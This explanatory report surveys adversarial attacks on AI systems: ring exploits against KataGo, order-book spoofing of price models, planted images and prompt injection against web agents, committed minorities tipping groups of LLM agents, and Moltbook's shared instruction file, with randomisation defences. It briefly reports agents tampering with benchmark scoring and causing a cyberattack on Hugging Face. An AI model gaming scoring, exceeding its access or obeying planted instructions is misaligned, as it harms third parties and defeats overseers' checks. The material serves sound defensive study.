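The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired KataGo, using 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training had. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. At 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good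 home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

KataGo's developer suggested that its network had learned a shortcut for judging whether a group of stones is safe, one that passes information between neighbouring points and fails on large rings of stones. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* estimates that a method of this kind would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so ordinary training would do little to replace it.

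Without further training, the attacker won only 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it often mispredicted theirs. But these programs are much more vulnerable to the strategy than these figures suggest. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from records of the games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 search steps per move. The expert also won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players used the same strategy to beat ELF OpenGo and two more programs, FineArt and Sai. A low transfer rate for one exact attack therefore doesn't show that other models are safe from an adapted version.

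### Three attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which an opponent was building the trap. The original attacker soon stopped winning in most tests. After further training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps with a slightly different version of the trap.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two new ones. For the first new repair, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They trained new attackers against each repaired program.

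| Repair | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known traps, December 2023 | New trick | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known traps, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known traps, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

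The new trick led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The nine-round test used two different attacking programs. One won 81% of games with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program had, but won only 4% at 4,096 steps. The other won 42% at the highest setting and used 26% as much computing power as the defended program.

The vision transformer also lost 2.5% of games at 512 search steps to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. This is good evidence that the older network design did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself, because it gives the program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They don't rule out that a much larger transformer or another design would fix the problem.

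The repairs stopped the particular attacks that KataGo had trained against and increased the computing power needed to attack it. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But KataGo did not learn a general defense against the ring. People find the different versions of the ring almost equally easy to defend against, yet each new version could fool a program that had learned to handle the earlier ones. A defender who tests only against earlier attacks may therefore stop every one and still be vulnerable to new ones.

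### Fooling models that predict prices

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, applied the same ideas to the order book. They trained three types of model on Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia: a linear model, a standard neural network, and an LSTM (a network designed for sequences). Each model read one minute of average prices, weighted by the number of shares on offer at each price, and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An edge of a few percentage points is typical of profitable models.

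The attacker could add orders at the ten best prices on each side of the book. With full knowledge of the standard network and the whole minute of data, the attacker cut the network's accuracy on Ford from 36.6% to 7.2%. The added orders were worth about $24,000 on average and made up 0.4% of the shares in the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about twenty times as much as Ford's and traded less, so the attacker could not adjust the book as finely.

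A real attacker can't see the future and rarely knows a rival's model. Goldblum and colleagues therefore designed a universal sequence of orders to force one chosen prediction, and tested it on data and models that they hadn't used in designing it. The table shows how often it worked on Ford, counting only cases where the model would otherwise have predicted correctly and the forced prediction was wrong.

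| Model attacked | Orders designed on the linear model | Orders designed on the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Standard network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The false orders made up only about 1% of the order book. They fooled the LSTM most often, although neither sequence was designed using it. In the direct attacks on Ford, the LSTM had lost the least accuracy of the three models, apparently because its structure hid the information that the attacker needed to improve the orders step by step. A firm that tested the three models only with direct attacks would have concluded that the LSTM was the safest.

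The successful sequences are easy to interpret. To suggest a falling price, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe ordinary spoofing as a naive, hand-made version of this attack, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues make the same comparison in their work on simulated spoofing. The automated version may be harder for regulators to spot because it needs so few orders.

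These results show that small orders can change predictions, but they do not show that an attacker could make money. The experiment replayed old data, so other traders could not react to the false orders, and the models did not trade. The models were also simpler than the best proprietary systems. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about universal attacks on three other prediction models, including when the attacker did not know which model it was attacking.

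### Transfer between current models

Many agents read screenshots, so an attacker can attack them by planting an adversarial image on a web page. Recent studies differ sharply on how well such attacks transfer between models. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the attacker makes tiny changes to pixels or uses content that any model can read.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refined 180 web pages with planted instructions against agents running on one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and kept the pages that succeeded in at least two of three runs. The researchers then tested these pages, unchanged, on agents running on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The pages compromised the new agents between 80% and 97% of the time, whichever defence the agents used. Keeping only successful pages inflates these rates, but even if every discarded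 page had failed on the new models, at least 59% of the original 180 would have worked.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports that images with altered pixels took control of web agents in 88% to 100% of attempts on pages from Amazon, Walmart and Target. Rewording the user's request lowered this only to between 84% and 96%. The attack also worked on upgraded and retrained versions of the same model. On models of a different design, it changed their confidence but did not reliably control their actions. An operator therefore can't assume that an update will stop an old image from working, though switching to an unrelated model is more likely to.

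Two models with different names may still share parts. Many models that handle both images and text combine a language model with a vision encoder, which converts an image into numbers. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks transferred well between similar encoders and poorly between different groups of encoders. Sharing a language model made little difference. To judge how varied a population of image-reading agents is, a defender would need to know which encoders the agents use, which commercial developers may not disclose.

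Attackers can compensate by designing an image against several encoders at once. *ADVEDM* (2025) did this with four encoders, then tried the images on commercial models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The success rates of its two methods were about 20% and 30% lower than when the researchers knew more about the target. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier methods transfer weakly because they fit only the final layer of the model used to design the attack, which suggests that better methods could reduce this drop. *DarkLLM* (2026) produced single patterns that fooled both CLIP, which matches images with text, and SAM, which outlines objects.

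Transfer can also fail for mundane reasons. *BadWorld* (2026) attacked two models that generate video of a changing scene. Images designed to attack the first model lowered the second's image-quality score from 0.553 to 0.515, but images designed to attack the second had almost no effect on the first. The models work at different resolutions, and resizing the images probably destroyed the fine pattern the attack relied on. *MIRAGE* (2026) also describes a trade-off between hiding an attack and making it transfer.

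Attacks on the safety training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests also transfer unevenly. *PHANTOM* (2026) found that their success varied widely between models.

An input can make an agent act unsafely without containing a planted instruction or a distorted image. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) collected harmless-looking rewordings of ordinary tasks that had made one computer-operating agent do something unsafe, then tried each rewording three times on other agents. The two most resistant agents, both open models, did something unsafe at least once for 35% and 38% of the rewordings. Rewordings that had worked on Claude Opus transferred better than those that had worked on the smaller Claude Haiku. An attacker might therefore do best to find inputs that work on the strongest available agent, then use them against the cheaper agents that more people run.

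## Agents that copy one another

In most of the attacks described so far, every agent had to read the attacker's signal directly. When agents also read one another's decisions, an attacker can reach many of them indirectly. A few compromised agents make a choice, others copy it, and the rest treat the copies as further evidence. In the debate among trading analysts, for example, repetition made a false claim look like a consensus.

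Researchers study this process with a committed minority, a group of agents that push one choice whatever the others do. These agents could be accounts that an attacker created, or ordinary agents that follow a planted instruction or rely on a poisoned data source. The critical mass is the size of the smallest committed minority that can win over the rest of the population.

### Twelve agents and a security alert

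*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) measured how far a committed minority could shift a group of 12 agents that checked security alerts. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. An agent could dismiss an alert or escalate it, which kept it open for human review. All the agents saw the same alert throughout a run.

In each round, the researchers drew 12 pairs of agents at random. The agents in each pair chose without seeing each other's current choice. Each then stored both choices and its partner's job title in a memory of its last five encounters, which it read before choosing again. Agents could influence one another only through this memory.

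All 12 agents were honest for the first 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced some of them with attackers that always dismissed the alert. The main tests used 2, 4 or 5 attackers, who gave a fixed, expert-sounding reason for every dismissal, while the honest agents' reasons stayed hidden.

Even without attackers, the groups behaved differently from a single agent. Two of the alerts described almost the same data transfer to an approved backup company, but in one a minor log entry was missing, and in the other the entry had arrived late and matched the records. An agent deciding alone dismissed the missing-entry alert 39% of the time and the late-entry alert 34% of the time. In groups, the rates were about 26% and 54%, a change that testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed.

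For an agent deciding alone, the gap between the two alerts almost vanished when the prompt listed dismissal first. In the group runs, the prompt always listed escalation first, so they don't show whether the groups would diverge as much if dismissal came first.

### Forecasting an attack from normal operation

Magistrali and Shani then used only logs from rounds without attackers to forecast how the late-entry groups would respond to them. They began with a response curve, g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when its memory contains d dismissals by partners. Honest agents' behavior varied enough that the logs included every count from 0 to 5. They later made a separate curve for the missing-entry alert, where the probability rose from 0.21 with no remembered dismissals to 0.66 with five.

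The next step is to work out how many dismissals the agents will see during an attack. If k of the N agents are attackers and the honest agents dismiss with probability m, the probability that a random encounter shows a dismissal is

φ = ((N − k)m + k) / N

With 12 agents, 4 attackers and m = 0.65, φ is (8 × 0.65 + 4) / 12, or 0.77. The model treats an agent's five memories as independent, each with probability φ of being a dismissal. The honest agents' average response is then

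F(m) = Σ C(5, d) × φ^d × (1 − φ)^(5 − d) × g(d), summed from d = 0 to 5

where C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the five memories. Each term multiplies the probability of remembering exactly d dismissals by the response to that number. The forecast is the fixed point, the value of m at which F(m) = m. When honest agents dismiss at this rate, what they see of one another leads them to keep doing so.

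Applying these formulas to the missing-entry curve gives a fixed point of about 0.25 without attackers. If six attackers replace honest agents, φ rises to about 0.63 before the remaining honest agents change their behavior, which raises their dismissal rate to 0.39. Their extra dismissals then enter one another's memories and raise the rate to 0.43, and it settles at 0.45. About 0.14 of the increase comes directly from the attackers, and another 0.06 comes from copying among honest agents.

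The table compares the forecasts for the late-entry alert with the honest agents' average probability of dismissing it, which was about 0.54 without attackers.

| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

Magistrali and Shani finalized these forecasts before running the attacks. The forecasts' average error was about a third of the error from drawing straight lines between the results of earlier real attacks with 1, 3 and 6 attackers. They had used those earlier attacks to help choose the type of model, but not as data for the curve.

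The match is partly luck, because two errors in the model nearly cancelled out. In groups of up to 48 agents, the forecasts were within 0.05 of the outcome but consistently too high. They were much worse on the missing-entry alert. After 30 rounds with six attackers, the forecast was 0.48, but the honest agents had reached 0.60.

The agents also had a reason to copy one another, because under the rules in their prompt, matching a partner earned 100 points and differing lost 50. The experiment therefore shows which choice a group settles on when its members are rewarded for agreeing, but not whether they would copy one another without that incentive.

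These tests also used ambiguous alerts. When the prompt included a rule against dismissing an alert with a missing record, six attackers had little effect. The honest agents dismissed that alert 1% of the time when the attackers gave no reasons and 5% when they did. The researchers could not test their forecasts on Qwen, Phi or Gemma models because these usually gave one answer to an alert with near certainty, leaving too little variation to build a curve.

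### After the attackers leave

In another test on the late-entry alert, six attackers stayed for 5 or 30 rounds before new honest agents replaced them. Thirty rounds after the replacement, the average probability of dismissal was 0.53 in both cases, close to its level before the attack. But only five of the eight groups in each case ended within 0.05 of their own starting level.

Magistrali and Shani called a group captured if at least three-quarters of its honest agents were dismissing the alert at the end of three rounds in a row. In four captured groups, they removed the six attackers without replacing them. All four groups left the captured state but later returned to it. This may have been ordinary fluctuation, since some groups that never had attackers also met the definition of capture.

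The averages recover because the response curve is fairly shallow. In the model, when the honest agents' dismissal rate rises slightly, it causes a further rise of at most the original rise multiplied by five times the largest step in the curve. On the missing-entry alert, the largest step is 0.17, from four remembered dismissals to five, which makes the multiplier about 0.86. Each rise therefore causes a smaller one, and the disturbance dies out once the attackers are gone. A shift could sustain itself if the multiplier were above 1. For the late-entry alert it was 0.90, with a margin of error that reached slightly above 1.

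Letting honest agents read one another's reasons gave mixed results. On the missing-entry alert, three attackers raised the dismissal rate from 26% to 47% when reasons were hidden. When reasons were visible, the rate was 43% without attackers and 41% with them. The attackers no longer had any apparent effect, but reading the reasons had made agents more willing to dismiss the alert even without attackers. On the late-entry alert, visible reasons cut the effect of six attackers from 14 percentage points to 3, but every group was still captured, on average slightly sooner than when reasons were hidden.

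### Minorities that overturn conventions

The idea of measuring critical mass in language models came from experiments on conventions, such as which of two equally good names to use for something. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same letter, using the same 100-point gain and 50-point loss. Once a population of 24 or 48 agents had settled on one letter, they added a committed minority that always chose the other.

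The critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. In a population of 48, 2% is a single agent. An earlier experiment with people found a critical mass of 25%. Agents running on Llama-3.1-70B abandoned one of the letters without any attackers.

Testing agents individually did not show which letter would be harder to displace. Agents running on that model were about equally likely to start with Q or M, but by their third encounter they leaned towards M, because they responded differently to the same mix of successes and failures depending on the letter. Populations then tended to settle on M.

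Agents that resist replacing a convention with one alternative may accept a different one. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a minority of 3% moved a population of DeepSeek agents from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Attackers could sometimes do this with a smaller minority by first moving the population to a third word and then to their target. This occasionally worked even when no number of attackers could move the population to the target directly. Fewer than 10% of such two-step routes reduced the total number of attackers needed, but an attacker only has to find one, and a defender who tests only the direct route could miss it.

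The attackers' position in a network also affects how many of them are needed. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents using choice probabilities recorded from four models. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median critical mass was 35% when the attackers were the least connected agents, 16% when they were in random positions and 3% when they were the best connected. For most models, these networks were easier to tip than populations in which any agent could meet any other. Tests that pair agents at random, as Magistrali and Shani's did, may therefore make a population look safer than it would be in use.

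### Copying without a reward

Agents can also conform when nobody asks them to. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from cats or dogs to gun rights or gun control. An agent saw a list of the opinions the others supported and had to choose one of the two. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing, and agents had no memory, even of their own last choice.

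Let x be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. The probability that an agent chose A closely followed

P(x) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(x + h))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning towards A. When β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, the population has two stable states and can stay on the side its members would not otherwise favour. With β = 2, for example, this can happen if h is between about −0.27 and 0.27.

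More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call such a state misaligned, but in many of the pairs neither opinion is a safety failure.

Researchers added stubborn agents to a population of 50 and later withdrew them to test whether a shift would last. Adding 35 stubborn agents reversed the Gemma agents' majority view on how to classify gender, and the reversal lasted after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 produced only a temporary shift. The stubborn agents were a large part of the enlarged population in both cases, but for some other pairs fewer than 10% were enough.

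The lasting shifts are consistent with the recovery that Magistrali and Shani observed, because in both models a shift can outlast the attackers only if the agents respond strongly enough to one another. Temperature may explain some of the difference. De Marzo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, while Magistrali and Shani used 0.7 and calculated that at 0.2 their figure of 0.90 would rise to 1.19, so their model would no longer guarantee recovery. But De Marzo and colleagues saw no significant change between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5. Their bare prompt may matter more, since it gave the agents only other agents' opinions to base their own on.

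De Marzo and colleagues also point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, not to the true make-up of the population. An attacker with few agents can therefore imitate a larger minority by posting more often than everyone else or inventing opinions.

### Who gains from a forecast

A defender could use logs from normal operation to estimate how many compromised agents a system can tolerate. The logs would also show which decisions a group makes differently from its individual members, and the operator could write an explicit rule for those cases or send them to a person. This doesn't take much data. With only three attack-free runs of 15 rounds, the typical error in Magistrali and Shani's three main forecasts was about 0.013.

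An attacker can use the same calculation to work out which decision to target and how many agents to compromise. Magistrali and Shani acknowledge this dual use, and De Marzo and colleagues warn that critical fractions calculated from observed behaviour make targeted attacks possible.

Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage probably depends on who can see the logs. In a private system, only the operator can. Testing a single copy of the model is a poor substitute for the logs, since a forecast made that way overestimated the normal dismissal rate on the late-entry alert by 0.18. An outsider who knew the model, the prompt and the memory rules could run a group of copies instead. On a public network, anyone can record how agents respond to one another. The attacker then has the easier task, because they need only one vulnerable decision, while the defender has to protect every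 decision.

### Moltbook and the shared instruction file

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the largest public example of such a network. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read files and run commands on its owner's computer. Joining the site gives an agent the recurring task of fetching a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook and following its instructions. Moltbook cut the interval from four hours to 30 minutes in February. Within days of the launch, Willison (2026) warned in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* about what could happen if the site's owner turned malicious or someone hacked the site.

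Changes to Moltbook's instructions seem to have changed how its agents behaved. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived versions of the site's instruction files with 40 days of activity by more than 120,000 agents. In February, new limits on agents in their first 24 hours reduced their activity by 88%, though the site may have enforced those limits itself. Around 1 March, the site introduced a new heartbeat file with an instruction not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the file. These are before-and-after comparisons on a fast-changing site, with only four days of data after the March change.

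The agents showed much less sign of influencing one another. In 86% of conversations, no reply received a further reply. About 65% of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they answered, and 91% of authors never returned to their own threads. An attacker who gained control of the shared file would probably influence more agents than a committed minority posting on the site.

The security company Wiz came close to demonstrating an attack of this kind. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz researchers found on 31 January that anyone could take over any account. Early the next day, they found that anyone could also edit any post, including posts that thousands of agents read. They edited one post to prove it, and Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours. They did not show that they could change the heartbeat file, and they report no mass hijacking. They also found only about 17,000 owners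 behind 1.5 million registered agents, so people running many accounts may explain some of the apparent coordination.

Other studies measured how many risky posts the agents could encounter. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that could prompt other agents to act, though most of these posts may not have been malicious. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 1.48% of 228,684 posts as explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords or make agents run commands. It also found spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. Neither percentage measures how many agents obeyed.

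The harm researchers have recorded on Moltbook is more mundane. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents had published login keys, and that automated cryptocurrency posts filled most of the largest community. In a more serious case elsewhere, Passaro and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 while working on a benchmark. The agents coordinated efforts to tamper with the benchmark's scoring, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Passaro and colleagues mention no outside attacker.

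## Randomised and diverse agents as a defence

All the attacks described so far depend on forecasting how agents will respond, so an obvious defence is to make agents less predictable, which can be done in four ways. With random choice, an agent decides partly by chance, so the same input can lead to different actions. With diversity, agents follow different rules, though each agent's rule may be fixed. Secrecy hides the rule from outsiders, as Google does with most of its ranking signals. Change over time replaces the rule every so often, so what an attacker has learned may no longer apply.

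An attacker can often work out an agent's secret decision rule by experimenting, as the Waze researchers did, and can experiment again each time the rule is updated. Randomising the agent's choices can work even against an attacker who knows the whole rule, because the attacker still can't know in advance how each random choice will turn out.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two equally valuable buildings, and a thief watches for a few weeks before robbing one. If the guard stands at the same building every night, the thief robs the other and always succeeds. If the guard tosses a coin each night to choose a building, the thief succeeds only half the time, even if the thief knows about the coin.

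A guard who chooses at random between two targets of unequal value should favour the more valuable one. Suppose building A holds $3 million, building B holds $1 million, and the guard stands at A with probability p. A thief gains an average of 3(1 − p) million dollars by robbing A and p million by robbing B, and will choose whichever is larger. The guard therefore does best by making the two equal, at p = 0.75, where the average loss is $750,000. Randomising with the wrong weights can be worse than not randomising at all. If the guard used a fair coin, the thief would always rob A and take $1.5 million on average, whereas keeping the guard at A permanently would limit the loss to $1 million.

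### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Los Angeles International Airport has more roads and terminals than its police can watch. The police used to alternate their vehicle checkpoints, so a checkpoint used one day was closed the next. In August 2007 they began trials of ARMOR, a program that places checkpoints at random, with weighted probabilities, and in November they extended it to patrols with dogs. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), who built the program, describe it in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*.

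ARMOR lists every way to place the available checkpoints in a given period. For each placement and each road an attacker might use, it assigns one score to the police and one to the attacker. The scores depend on the chance of catching someone in that road's traffic, the damage an attack there would do, and the type of attacker. ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting. The police commit to a probability for each placement, and each type of attacker learns these probabilities, then picks the best target or stays away. ARMOR calculates the probabilities that give the police the highest average score and uses them to draw a schedule at random.

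In one example, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and road C leads to little of value. A likely solution is to guard A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. The largest real problem had 784 ways to send dog teams to seven terminals.

The weights made a large difference in the researchers' calculations. Three dog teams placed by ARMOR scored better than six placed with equal probability at every terminal. On one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. But ARMOR's schedule was almost certain to score higher, because ARMOR chooses it to maximise the score in the same model.

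Schedules also varied from week to week. One checkpoint accounted for under 5% of deployments in the first week the researchers examined and 24% in the second. Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint when they had specific intelligence, but frequent manual changes would have undermined the calculated randomness, since people are bad at behaving randomly. ARMOR therefore warned them when an override went strongly against its probabilities.

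Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that these arrests do not prove the schedule was responsible, because there was no controlled comparison. Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* later reported that the US Transportation Security Administration was evaluating a more sophisticated successor.

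The airport is unusually well suited to random choice because an attacker there needs to get past one particular checkpoint, probably has only one try and risks arrest. Someone who plants a signal for thousands of software agents can usually try again and often doesn't care which of them respond.

### Noise and diversity in a population

Adding independent noise to each agent's behaviour does little to stop an attacker who wants a large total. If 10,000 agents each act on a planted signal with probability 0.6, each agent's action is uncertain, but the expected total is 6,000, with a standard deviation of about 49. In the trading simulation described earlier, adding a random amount to each learner's price likewise did not make the learners much harder to spoof.

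Random choice helps more when it replaces the response to the attacker's signal. If the 50 agents in the two-road game had ignored the warning and each tossed a fair coin, about 25 would have taken each road, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and trips would have averaged about 61 minutes instead of 95. But agents that ignore notices also miss true ones about a blocked road. Similarly, traders that ignore the order book cannot be fooled by it, but they lose the information it contains.

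An agent loses less by randomising something that carries no useful information. If every shopping agent shuffled the listings before reading them, GPT-4.1's preference for the top-left position would favour each product equally often, and a seller who paid for that position would gain nothing from it.

Other kinds of randomness are weaker defences. Rewording users' requests barely weakened the adversarial images that took control of web agents, and raising the temperature of coding models made them invent more package names.

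Diversity reduces the total number of agents that act on any one signal. If the 10,000 agents form five equal groups that respond to different signals, one signal reaches 2,000 agents, of which about 1,200 act. The attacker can still reach every agent by planting five signals. This takes little effort if a signal is a web page, but it could be difficult if each one requires money or privileged access.

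Real groups are rarely so separate. Suppose an attack built for one of k equal groups always works on that group and works on each agent in the other groups with probability t, the transfer rate. The share of the population it reaches is

[1 + (k − 1)t] / k

With five groups, that share is 20% if t is 0, 36% if t is 0.2 and 84% if t is 0.8. The share never falls below t, however many groups there are. So once there are several groups, a defender gains more from finding models with different weaknesses than from adding more models.

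### Random delay

Random delay spreads out agents' actions without changing how many agents act. If 10,000 agents send a request in the same second, a service has to handle all 10,000 at once. If each agent waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, the average rate is 10,000 / 600, or about 17 requests a second, and in most seconds the service receives between 9 and 25. This protects things that recover between requests, such as a server, a road or a market in which new buyers keep arriving. It doesn't protect a vote, because only the final count matters.

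A delay also leaves time for corrections. Suppose a news agency retracts a false headline after two minutes. With random waits of up to ten minutes, only about a fifth of the agents will have acted by then, and the rest can cancel if they check the news again before acting. But agents also wait five minutes on average before acting on true news. A trader who competes on speed has little reason to accept this delay unless everyone else does too, so an exchange or a platform may have to impose it.

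A large enough population can overwhelm any fixed delay, as happened in the crash simulation when each agent had its own decision cycle.

### Secrecy and change

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that hiding a model's architecture is not a justified defence, because attacks can transfer between models. Hiding the data an agent relies on can work better. When an exchange in the simulated markets hid the best price levels, spoofing sometimes stopped altogether, but honest traders also lost information.

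Changing a system helps when an attack costs more to rebuild than it earns before the next change. If an attack earns $100 a day and costs $500 to rebuild, it is profitable only if the system stays the same for more than five days. The changes also have to be hard to predict. Under their old routine, the airport police moved their checkpoints every day, but they followed a pattern that an observer could have used to work out the next location.

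### Repeated tries against a random classifier

Many researchers have built randomised defences for image classifiers, in which the same image goes through different internal processing each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, showed that this can help an attacker who keeps trying. If a classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability p, the probability that it does so N times in a row is

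p^N

If a randomised classifier has a 95% chance of resisting an adversarial image on each independent try, it has a 36% chance of resisting all 20 tries, so the attacker succeeds at least once 64% of the time. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer to the same image every time, so resubmitting an image that failed does not help.

The fall from 0.95 to 0.36 assumes that every image has a 5% chance of fooling the classifier on each try. First-try accuracy would also be 95% if nine in ten images never fooled it and the rest did so half the time, but accuracy after 20 tries would then be about 90%. Repeated tries therefore help an attacker most when many inputs each have a small chance of success.

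Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attack attempts affect randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and chooses the label that most copies receive. They compared it with a version that used the same noise patterns every time. The random version was less robust against repeated attempts at every number of copies they tested, including the 100 that its designers had used.

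Researchers tested whether randomness contributed anything to three published defences. They fixed the noise in each one, then attacked both the original and the fixed-noise versions with full knowledge of the model.

| Defence | Method | Effect of fixing the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Majority vote over noisy copies | None with about five copies or more |
| EBM-Def | Adds noise, then adjusts the image to look more like the training data | Almost none |
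| DiffPure | Adds noise, then removes it with an image-generating model | Accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% |

DiffPure is the exception, because about a quarter of its accuracy under attack depended on varying the noise, though most of its protection came from cleaning the image. It needed very little variation. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns gave 83% accuracy, and alternating between three matched the random version.

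The case against randomness is weaker when the attacker doesn't know the model and has to learn from its answers. If a small change to an image is followed by a different answer, the attacker can't easily tell whether the change or chance caused it. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness makes this kind of attack harder, and that randomised smoothing has a mathematical guarantee of robustness, which it loses if the noise is fixed. For defences against attackers who know the model, they recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because it makes testing harder.

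### Averaging out the randomness

An attacker who has a copy of a randomised model can average over the randomness. Suppose a small change to a pixel raises the model's score for a wrong answer by 0.001, but random processing typically moves that score up or down by 0.01. The attacker can learn almost nothing from one run about whether the change helped. Averaging 400 runs reduces the error to 0.01/√400, or 0.0005, which is small enough to begin to reveal the effect.

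In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues published a general method based on this idea, called expectation over transformation. The attacker samples the random processing many times and calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's error in each sample. The attacker then averages these effects, changes the image to raise the average error, and repeats the process. The resulting image fools the model under most random draws. One earlier defence applied random transformations to each image, and its designers reported that it made networks much more robust. According to Lucas and colleagues, attackers later overcame it by applying the same transformations while designing their images.

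Attackers can average out noise added to one model because the noise leaves the model's underlying tendencies in place. Choosing at random between different models can remove a weakness that averaging would exploit. Suppose a mail service has two spam filters, and each stops every message that gets past the other. A spammer who knows which filter is in use always succeeds, but choosing the filter by a fair coin toss stops half of the messages, as in the guard's problem. The coin toss does not stop messages that can get past both filters. The formula for k groups also gives the average success rate here, with k as the number of filters and t as the transfer rate between them.

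*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) cites a theoretical result about defenders who can choose among several classifiers. The best policy is either to pick one at random with equal probability or to always use the most accurate one, depending on how much the defender values robustness over accuracy.

Yang and Chen also found that models that look different may share weaknesses. They trained 100 decision trees, simple models that classify data through a series of yes-or-no tests, on a spam dataset with 57 features. Nine features appeared in at least 80% of the trees, so a spammer who changed those nine could affect nearly all the trees. Yang and Chen then made training avoid easily exploited features and used a random subset of the trees for each decision, which improved robustness on spam and intrusion data.

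A small example in their paper shows how the method makes more work for the spammer. The spammer has to change one feature to get past a single tree, two to get past a majority of three trees, and three when the filter accepts a message only if two particular trees both classify it as genuine. Part of the increase from two to three comes from the stricter rule, which would probably also block more genuine mail.

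### Repeated attempts on current agents

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a planted instruction can fail once and work the next time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how easily attackers could hijack agents and concluded that trying an attack several times may give more realistic results. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the attacks' average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% with repeated attempts.

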